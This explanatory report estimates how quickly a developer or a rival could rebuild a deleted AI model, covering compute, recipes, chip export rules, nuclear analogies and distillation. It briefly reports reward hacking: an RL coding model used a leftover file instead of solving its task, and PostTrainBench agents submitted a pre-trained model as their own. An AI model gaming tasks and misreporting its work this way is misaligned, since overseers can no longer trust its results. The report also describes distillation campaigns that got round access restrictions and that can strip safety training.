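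Adding chips also speeds up reinforcement learning less than it speeds up training the base model. Cursor says that one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model writes these one after another, so extra chips let it make more attempts at once but can't make a single attempt much faster. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1. The extra run took about 11% as much chip time as the base model, but 45% as many days.

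A developer that trains a model in more stages has more points to restart from. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If only the combined model were deleted, DeepSeek could repeat the last step with the expert models as teachers. If the experts were deleted too, it would have to retrain them first, though it could do so all at the same time.

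### Larger clusters and faster chips

In June 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published an announcement headed *CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes*. The two minutes were its time in a speed test that covers "only a small slice" of training, according to MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the test. The test starts from an existing checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 and stops when the model's prediction error reaches a set level.

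The results are more useful for measuring how much time extra chips save. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), CoreWeave reports training times of 5.54 minutes with 2,048 chips, 3.09 with 4,096 and 2.02 with 8,192. Four times as many chips made training 2.7 times as fast. CoreWeave calls this "near-linear", but the last doubling increased the speed by only half. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reports in the same collection that doubling its chips gave 76% to 80% of the ideal speed-up.

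Newer chips also help. In NVIDIA's own tests, each GB300, a recent chip, trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 trillion operations per second, compared with 368 trillion for each H100. If that ratio held for the whole run, 2,048 GB300s would cut the 57 days to about 17. If adding chips also gave the speedup CoreWeave measured, a complete rebuild on 8,192 GB300s would take about six days, plus any time lost to breakdowns.

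A developer can't shorten the run indefinitely by adding chips. At each step, a batch of text is split across the chips, and a larger cluster needs a larger batch to keep all its chips in use. Beyond a certain size, adding text to each batch improves the model less and less. MLCommons wanted realistic conditions in its test, so it requires batches of at least 15,360 sequences, the size DeepSeek's batches grew to in the original run.

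The largest developers could rebuild a model like DeepSeek-V3 with a small fraction of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, about 615,000. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have been 0.3% of SpaceXAI's total.

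A leading developer that destroys every checkpoint of its own newest model still faces a delay of weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. That comes to between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours, or roughly $170 million to $790 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Half a million H100s working with no loss of efficiency could repeat the run in 7 to 33 days. Clusters lose efficiency as they grow, so OpenAI would probably need longer, even with its much larger supply of chips.

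### Repeating the run without repeating the research

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These shares give a rough idea of how much a developer can save by keeping its recipe.

Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed that they had spent $216 million and $141 million, respectively, on this computing over twelve months. Denain and Wu compared these sums with the cost of the models that each company released in a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, since companies pay for a model's computing before they release it. To estimate that cost, they divided the number of operations used to produce each model by the chips' peak speed and utilisation, then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. They didn't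 know the exact utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

The article's figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which also published the article. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion spent in 2024. The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, and those documents included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI had also spread some research spending over several years, so Epoch AI had to guess how much belonged to 2024.

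The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu consider this too low because they could not also remove the research behind those models from the total.

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent more than nine on other research computing. Much of that research served other models, so OpenAI couldn't necessarily rebuild a given model for a tenth of its original cost. Some of the money also went into generating training text, which a developer would have to pay for again if it had lost the text. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

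The shares also don't measure how much time a surviving recipe saves. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a developer can't run them all at once on more chips. With the recipe, it can skip the whole sequence in a rebuild. For the first stage of fine-tuning, however, the Olmo team trained with four learning rates at the same time, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and chose the best result. To repeat that stage on the original base model, the team would need only the successful run, which would use a quarter of the chips but still take 36 hours.

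A rebuild may also need few people. In a recorded discussion about training GPT-4.5 in April 2025, OpenAI staff estimated that 5 to 10 people could retrain GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, using what the company had learned since. They assumed that this team would have the company's chips and software, which many other people had built. OpenAI has not published a test of the estimate. If it is right, a developer could lose nearly everyone who worked on a model and still rebuild it two years later, provided that the right few stayed.

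### The same ability costs less each year

A developer that waits before rebuilding will probably need less computing. OpenAI released GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) estimates that it cost about $43,000 to train, based on running 32 of Google's chips for a week. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672, using eight H100 chips for a day. By early 2026 his nanochat project could train a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

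The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. Faster chips caused some of the fall, and better training text and methods caused the rest. The later models match GPT-2's ability but are not copies of it.

Training large models now takes less compute too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, took 2.788 million on slightly weaker chips and performed as well or better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Most of the elevenfold reduction seems to come from the mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, also an elevenfold difference.

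If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, needed three months to retrain its assistant today, a 2.5-fold fall each year would, at the same spending, cut this to about five weeks after one year and two weeks after two. The pace for GPT-2 may not apply to a large commercial assistant, and Tarn would have to adopt newer methods to benefit from it. But a regulator that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of use shouldn't expect the delay to stay as long as it was on the day of deletion.

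### What would slow a rebuild

Training records can disappear soon. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026), a study of how to teach language models the contents of documents, used models of several sizes. The researchers could recover the smaller models' settings from saved files and logs. For three larger models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, their archive had the settings for the last stage of training but not the original settings or logs for the first two stages. A company would probably keep better records of its main product than of a side experiment, but anyone who had to guess at missing settings would have to do trial runs again.

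Some of the training text may be unavailable as well. A licence for a newspaper's archive may have expired since the first run, and web pages may have disappeared if the developer stored only their addresses. Losing a small source would hardly matter, but if the developer lost a large one, it would have to find a substitute and work out again how much of each source to use, which could take longer than some of the training stages.

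Old training programs may not run on new machines. For the 2026 speed tests, the British company KRAI reused code that NVIDIA had written for an earlier round. The code depended on two software tools that KRAI's machine, the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, did not support. KRAI had to rewrite part of the code before it could start improving the speed.

Settings that suit one cluster can also be wasteful on another. The computer maker HPE ran a test based on Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300 chips, and at first it took 475 minutes. After HPE used smaller batches and shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, the test took 50 minutes. A developer that rebuilds on fewer chips than before may therefore need new settings to avoid a very slow run.

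Starting from scratch is also harder because the new base model will have different weights. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to search for the best post-training settings for each base model, since the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is not well developed. The old settings would be a good starting point for a retrained base model, but the developer might have to repeat part of the search.

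Reinforcement learning needs working tasks and graders, and someone has to watch for cheating. Cursor made some of its tasks by removing a feature from a working program and asking the model to write it again. In one case the model found a leftover file that described part of the deleted code, and used it to reconstruct the missing piece instead of solving the problem. Cursor's engineers found such tricks with monitoring tools. If they lost their corrections and rebuilt the model with the original tasks, they would probably have to find the same loopholes again.

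The developer may also have no chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development, and that it rented nearly all of this computing. A rebuild would take chips from one of these uses unless the company could rent more. Rebuilding an old model would take little computing, but repeating a run the size of GPT-4.5 could delay the next model by weeks. The developer might prefer to use the chips for the next model and never rebuild the old one.

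## How long would a rival without the files need?

A well-equipped rival would probably match a leading model within four to ten months of its release, judging by how quickly competitors have caught up. The rival never had the developer's datasets, code or checkpoints, so destroying those files doesn't slow it down. It needs its own chips, training text, methods and experienced staff. A shortage of chips can delay it considerably, but secret know-how is a weaker barrier than it once was.

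### How far behind are the rivals?

Nobody seems to have timed a company rebuilding a competitor's deleted model. The closest substitute is the lag between the best closed models, which only their developers can run, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI measured this lag from January to May 2026 with its capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score. Open-weight models were four months behind on average, compared with three months in Epoch AI's previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

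For each day of the period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is lenient, and when they required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

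*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler method. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score on a test, such as 50%, and an open-weight model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. About 110 measurements on 17 tests gave a current lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

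Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a rival's model can do. The authors suspect that the gap is even larger in real work. But the tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

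When a deletion is meant to remove a dangerous ability, the lag in that ability matters more than the average lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The open-weight models AISI tested that were released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

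The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking.

Comparing countries instead of kinds of release gives a similar figure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

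The lag between closed and open-weight models may be shrinking over the long run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, it took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose the models and tests themselves.

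### Why a lag is not a rebuilding time

A lag measures the time between two finishing dates, and the second developer may have started years before the first one finished. Z.ai began in 2019, and its first GLM model dates from March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). When GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 in four months, Z.ai already had a trained team, working software and a series of earlier models. A company starting from nothing would need much longer.

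Lags are also counted from a model's release, which can come months after it finishes training. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-4 on the day it finished training, rivals would have needed about seven months more than a lag counted from its release suggests, unless they too were holding back finished models. They would have had no public model to study, either. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its figure may understate how far ahead those companies are.

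Tests can miss abilities that matter in practice. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher on the tests they chose. They think this is partly because Anthropic has better software around its model, and largely because test scores are an imperfect measure of usefulness.

The published lags are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached today, while a regulator needs to know how long rivals will take to match a model that exists now. That could take longer if the best closed models have just made an unusually large jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute says its measured lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will follow.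 Counting back six to seven months from the release of GLM-5.3 gives January or February, before those jumps.

Other reasons suggest that a rival could need less time than the lag. A leading company has closer competitors than the best open-weight developers. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era. If one of them deleted its best model, the other might therefore already have an equivalent. A government that prioritized a particular ability might also reach it sooner than a company that improves all its models' abilities at once.

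Despite these problems, a lag gives a rough idea of how much time a deletion can gain. Rivals don't wait for the deletion before they start to catch up. If they need L months from a model's release and the developer deletes the model a months after release, the time left is:

time gained ≈ L − a

Suppose rivals trail Tarn by seven months in the skills needed to break into power stations, and five months after Tarn releases its assistant, the regulator orders Tarn to destroy it. The order then keeps others from having the ability for about two months. If the regulator had taken eight months to decide, a rival would already have had the ability.

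A model that catches up may also reach far more people than the original did. If it is open-weight, anyone can download it, including groups that could not have trained one themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year.

### Chips

A rival with enough chips could repeat a run like DeepSeek-V3's in weeks, as the original developer could, but many rivals don't have enough. The United States has tried since 2022 to limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can use. Chinese companies avoided these limits by renting NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them.

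A new US rule restricts this practice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to avoid existing restrictions. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

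These units multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, units. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training computation to show how long four models would take to train on that many chips and on 2,048, the number DeepSeek used, at 35% utilisation.

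| Model and release date | Score on Epoch AI's index | Operations in training | Time on 2,048 chips | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 days | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 95 days | 8 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 years | 8 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 22 years | 60 years |

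A Chinese company with one data centre's entire unlicensed allowance could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in five months, but could not repeat GPT-5's training in any useful time. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", but even a large error would not change this conclusion.

However, a rival doesn't have to repeat the original computation. Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, using roughly 1% as much computing. Part of the saving may come from distillation, which means training on the answers of stronger models, and the two companies may have spent their computing on different things. Even so, the computing used to train a deleted model is a poor guide to how much a rival needs to match it.

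The first reports suggest that the chip rule will slow Chinese companies without stopping them. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still trailed the leaders by the same amount at release, a twelve-month gap between models instead of six would make Moonshot's best model three months older on average. Moonshot could fall further behind if its new models were also weaker.

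Moonshot's figure is an expected delay, not an observed one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from the start of the rule, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Z.ai, though, is already late in releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release in November. One person quoted by The Business Times blames this partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

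While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion weights. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times that size. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, GLM-5.3 also used an existing base model, the same one as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains came from post-training. A company short of chips can therefore keep improving its models for some time by reusing a base model.

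The new rule also formally removes an export control on AI model weights, which was part of a set of rules from January 2025 that officials had said they would not enforce. The US government now relies mainly on chip controls to hold rivals back.

### Text and published methods

Training text is a smaller obstacle for an established rival. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A rival without its own collection can download the text that the Allen Institute published with Olmo 3.

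Data from real use is harder to replace. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. A rival can't download this data, and lacking it may be one reason open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones.

Many methods are public. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, a way of processing long texts that compares each token with only the most relevant others. DeepSeek had published the method, so Z.ai did not have to invent it. Z.ai in turn released the software it used for GLM-5's reinforcement learning, so other developers can use it too. When a leading company keeps a method secret, rivals try to work it out from the finished product. Cloutier and colleagues describe a normal cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead, and the others identify the main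 advances and copy them in their own models.

### Can an invention be lost?

The strongest argument for know-how as a barrier comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the common claim that the bomb can't be uninvented because its physics is widely published. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on interviews with people who had designed them.

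Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can write down and copy, such as a blueprint or a computer file. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People learn it by working alongside someone who has it. For example, a bomb designer may sense when a computer simulation is misleading without being able to state a rule for it.

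If designing a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge that passes only from person to person, that knowledge disappears when the last designers die without training successors. The documents would survive, but a country that wanted the bomb again would have to rediscover much of what its designers once knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention "in an important (though qualified) sense". The qualification matters because the new designers would know from the start that a bomb is possible and would have the old documents to guide them.

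Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, applied the same idea to countries that give up their weapons but expect to rebuild them in a crisis. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, he warned that weapons design "can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence."

In a 1960s experiment, by contrast, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. In about three years they produced a design that experts considered credible, so capable newcomers could rediscover much of what weapons designers kept secret.

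However, the three physicists did not have to build anything. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs to build a real bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Much of the practical knowledge in that work might be harder for newcomers to rediscover on paper.

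AI fits the first part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument quite well. Engineers learn to judge from a loss curve whether a run is healthy, and Hugging Face's team said that published reports leave out most of what went wrong. But the argument's main condition is that design stops everywhere for a generation, and deleting one company's model doesn't stop anyone from training others. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart the whole system that produces the weapons, including materials, skills and institutions. A deletion order falls short of that standard because it removes one model and leaves in place the system for producing more.

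Knowledge also spreads at very different speeds in the two fields. In a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) counted five countries besides the United States that had mastered the bomb. Chinese AI companies have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023, at least on Epoch AI's index.

### Fogbank

The United States has had to recover nuclear know-how it had lost. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled most of the facility. When officials decided around 2000 to extend the life of the W76, they needed the material again.

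The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The weapons agency built a new facility, but the material it produced had problems. Fixing them cost $69 million more than planned and delayed the warhead programme by at least a year.

The Los Alamos laboratory later explained that the modern process went wrong because it removed an essential impurity that had been in one of the original ingredients. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known the impurity mattered, so better records of what they believed they were doing would not have been enough.

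An AI company's training mixture might work well partly because a filter happened to keep some useful text, without anyone at the company realising it. A rival that collected its own data and filtered it more strictly could then get a worse model and not know why.

But AI developers have several advantages over the Fogbank engineers. Code and settings are explicit knowledge, because a computer can't run an instruction that nobody has written. A developer can also test a suspicious step on a small model in a day or two. The Fogbank engineers had to reproduce one particular material, because the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and could no longer test a warhead that used a new one. A rival in AI can use any method that gives the same ability, and can measure the result immediately.

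Fogbank also illustrates a risk to the original developer rather than to rivals. The organisation that created the material lost the knowledge of how to make it after a break of more than ten years, with its factory gone. An AI company that stopped training models for ten years might have the same trouble with its old training recipes, though it would have little use for them by then.

### Horsepox

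Losing the original can matter little when a complete description survives, as a Canadian experiment shows. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, may no longer exist in nature, but researchers published its genetic sequence in 2006 from a sample collected in Mongolia 30 years earlier. In 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had made infectious horsepox virus from that sequence without any natural sample. They ordered ten pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and assembled them into a sequence of about 212,000 letters. The work took about half a year and cost around $100,000.

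The case caused alarm because the sequence of smallpox, which is far more dangerous to humans, is also public. Two laboratories still keep the last samples of smallpox, and destroying them would not make its return impossible.

A genetic sequence describes the finished virus exactly, so it resembles a model's weights much more than the recipe for training one. The experiment therefore suggests that deletion may not last for a model whose weights someone has already published or stolen, or for Open-1B, whose developers recorded enough to recompute every weight. A rival with neither the weights nor the training files is more like a biologist who knows that horsepox existed but has no sequence.

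The experiment also needed skill. Evans had worked with poxviruses for decades, and his laboratory knew how to handle and grow them. A World Health Organization report on the work said it hadn't required exceptional knowledge, but this judgement assumes a team with good general training in the field. The team had never made this virus before, but what it had learned from related viruses was enough.

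A rival that has trained similar models lacks only the know-how specific to the deleted one. Z.ai's engineers, for example, have never trained Claude, but they have trained a long series of GLM models, and most of the same skills apply. Lack of know-how is a much bigger barrier for a group that has never trained a large model.

### Open recipes and people who change jobs

Two fully open projects help a rival that lacks the original model's weights. A newcomer with enough chips can use the files published for Olmo 3 to repeat its training instead of designing a recipe. Marin, which began at Stanford University, also publishes its experiments while they are under way. Its researchers describe each experiment before they run it and keep the record public even if it fails. When the loss spiked repeatedly during one run of a 32-billion-weight model, they recorded both the remedies that failed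 and the change of architecture that worked.

Records like these turn some tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. An engineer who sees a similar spike can look up what Marin's team tried and save days of experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi would still expect some skills to come only from experience, but each recorded failure leaves less to learn that way.

Open recipes help less with the most capable models. Olmo 3 and Marin show how to train models of up to 32 billion weights, while GLM-5.5 will have about 3 trillion. Training at that scale causes problems that smaller runs don't have. The leading companies don't publish their recipes, and most open-weight developers release the finished model without the training text. A newcomer could therefore use public instructions to build a good model of an earlier generation, but would have to work out the remaining steps alone or hire people who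 know them.

Hiring experienced people is often quicker. The French company Mistral started in April 2023 with founders from Meta and Google DeepMind, two of whom had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They left their old employers' files behind but could use what they had learned there, and Mistral released its first model five months after it started. In December 2023 it released Mixtral 8x7B, which, according to Cloutier and colleagues, brought open-weight models closer to GPT-4.

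Rivals can get hints about a company's research even from its hiring. Cloutier and colleagues mention that OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI that plans ahead, was one of the signs that the company was working on reasoning models before it released o1-preview.

An engineer who copies a former employer's code can face a lawsuit for stealing trade secrets, but is free to use general skills in a new job. California, where many AI companies have their offices, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A regulator can order a company to destroy its files, but former staff will still know how they made them.

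### AI agents that reproduce research

AI agents could make know-how even less important, because a rival can use them in place of some experienced staff. They are already good at reproducing research when they have the original files. In CORE-Bench, a test by researchers at Princeton University, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. In December 2025 one of the test's creators, Sayash Kapoor, declared it solved after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

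A rival without the files needs agents that can find a working method themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, tests something closer to this. The researchers gave agents a small base model, one H100 and ten hours, and asked them to improve the model's score on a particular test. The agents had to find or generate their own training data and choose their own methods. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models.

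An agent could beat the developers on a narrow goal. An agent asked to make one of Google's small Gemma models better at using software tools brought its score to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. This result is more relevant than the average for someone who wants to restore one dangerous skill rather than a good general assistant. Ten hours on one chip is also very little computing time, and the agents in this comparison date from early 2026 or before, so current ones should do better.

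Some agents cheated by downloading a model its developer had already post-trained and submitting it as their own work. The researchers counted this as a failure, but a rival that only wanted the ability back would consider doing the same a sensible shortcut.

Rivals don't depend on American companies for such agents. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai presents GLM-5.2 as the highest-ranked open-weight model on PostTrainBench and two other tests of long programming tasks. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where no supplier can cut them off.

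Agents can also work out things that a publisher meant to keep quiet for a while. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn newly public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A fix shows which lines of code changed but not how to exploit the mistake, so the model had to work that out. Reconstructing a training method from a short technical report is a similar problem, but the result is harder to check because it may take a long training run to find out whether the method works.

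That need for long runs limits how much agents can help a rival that is short of chips. An agent can propose a hundred data mixtures in an afternoon, but the rival still has to train models on them to find out which is best. If agents choose better experiments, the rival could save much of the computing used for research, but it will still need enough chips for the final run.

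## Can a deleted model be rebuilt from its outputs or from models derived from it?

A rival that has never seen a deleted model's files may have saved enough of its answers to train another model to do many of the same things. Former customers may also have versions they fine-tuned, and someone with several lightly fine-tuned versions can sometimes calculate the deleted weights almost exactly.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

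The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as passing abilities from a "teacher" model to a "student" that trains on its outputs. The student's developer first collects prompts that cover the skill the student should learn, such as fixing bugs in programs. It sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers, for example by running the corrected programs to check that they work. It then fine-tunes the student to predict each answer one token at a time, gives both models new tasks and compares the results. If the student does badly on one kind of task, the developer collects more of the teacher's answers to tasks of that kind and trains the student again.

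Once the teacher model has been deleted, nobody can ask it new questions, so the student model can learn only from the answers people saved. The developer can compare the two models only on tasks for which it kept the teacher's results.

Saved text also contains less information than the teacher did. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant training a student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the student could learn both numbers, but an ordinary conversation log contains only the word the teacher chose. Companies that sell access to their models don't give customers the information this method needs. A developer that wants to use this method has to train the student or save the teacher's probabilities before deleting the weights.

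Training on saved text can still be quick for someone who already has a base model. The first stage of the Olmo team's fine-tuning took 36 hours and used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. If Tarn's assistant had a million conversations a day with customers, each containing 2,000 tokens of answers, Tarn's logs would hold 20 billion tokens of answers after ten days.

Some abilities transfer much better than others. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on Olmo 3, a developer with no training programme for a skill can improve its model quickly by training it on a leading model's answers. But answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and it takes research to find out which ones help. Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts, but it can give the student a better start. *Distillation Defenses Easily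 Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that with further reinforcement learning, easily obtained answers can improve a student's reasoning as much as the teacher's full hidden reasoning would.

Distillation is likely to lose the teacher's safety training. If a student is trained only on good answers to programming questions, its training data contains few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request. Someone who distilled a deleted model could therefore restore a dangerous skill without the original developer's restraints.

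### Copying Claude

The best-documented distillation campaigns targeted models that were still in use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
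| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors |

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new version within 24 hours. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI also complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

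Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times as many as the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one distillation case involving its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos-class models.

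People disagree about how much the answers helped. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 7 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's set of example answers, and enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Interconnects still doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies' post-training, and says its effect on how far they trail American developers would be hard to measure.

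Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), disagree. In a joint advisory, they accuse six Chinese companies of distillation and call it the "core" of those companies' AI development. They say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure for the time saved. They also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 eight months after V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

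Settling the question would require training the same student model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and only the companies that collected the answers could do this properly. There is indirect evidence from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies report was trained on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though it scores lower than Kimi K3 on tests, and Anthropic's better software explains only part of this preference. Distillation may therefore copy tested skills more easily than other useful qualities.

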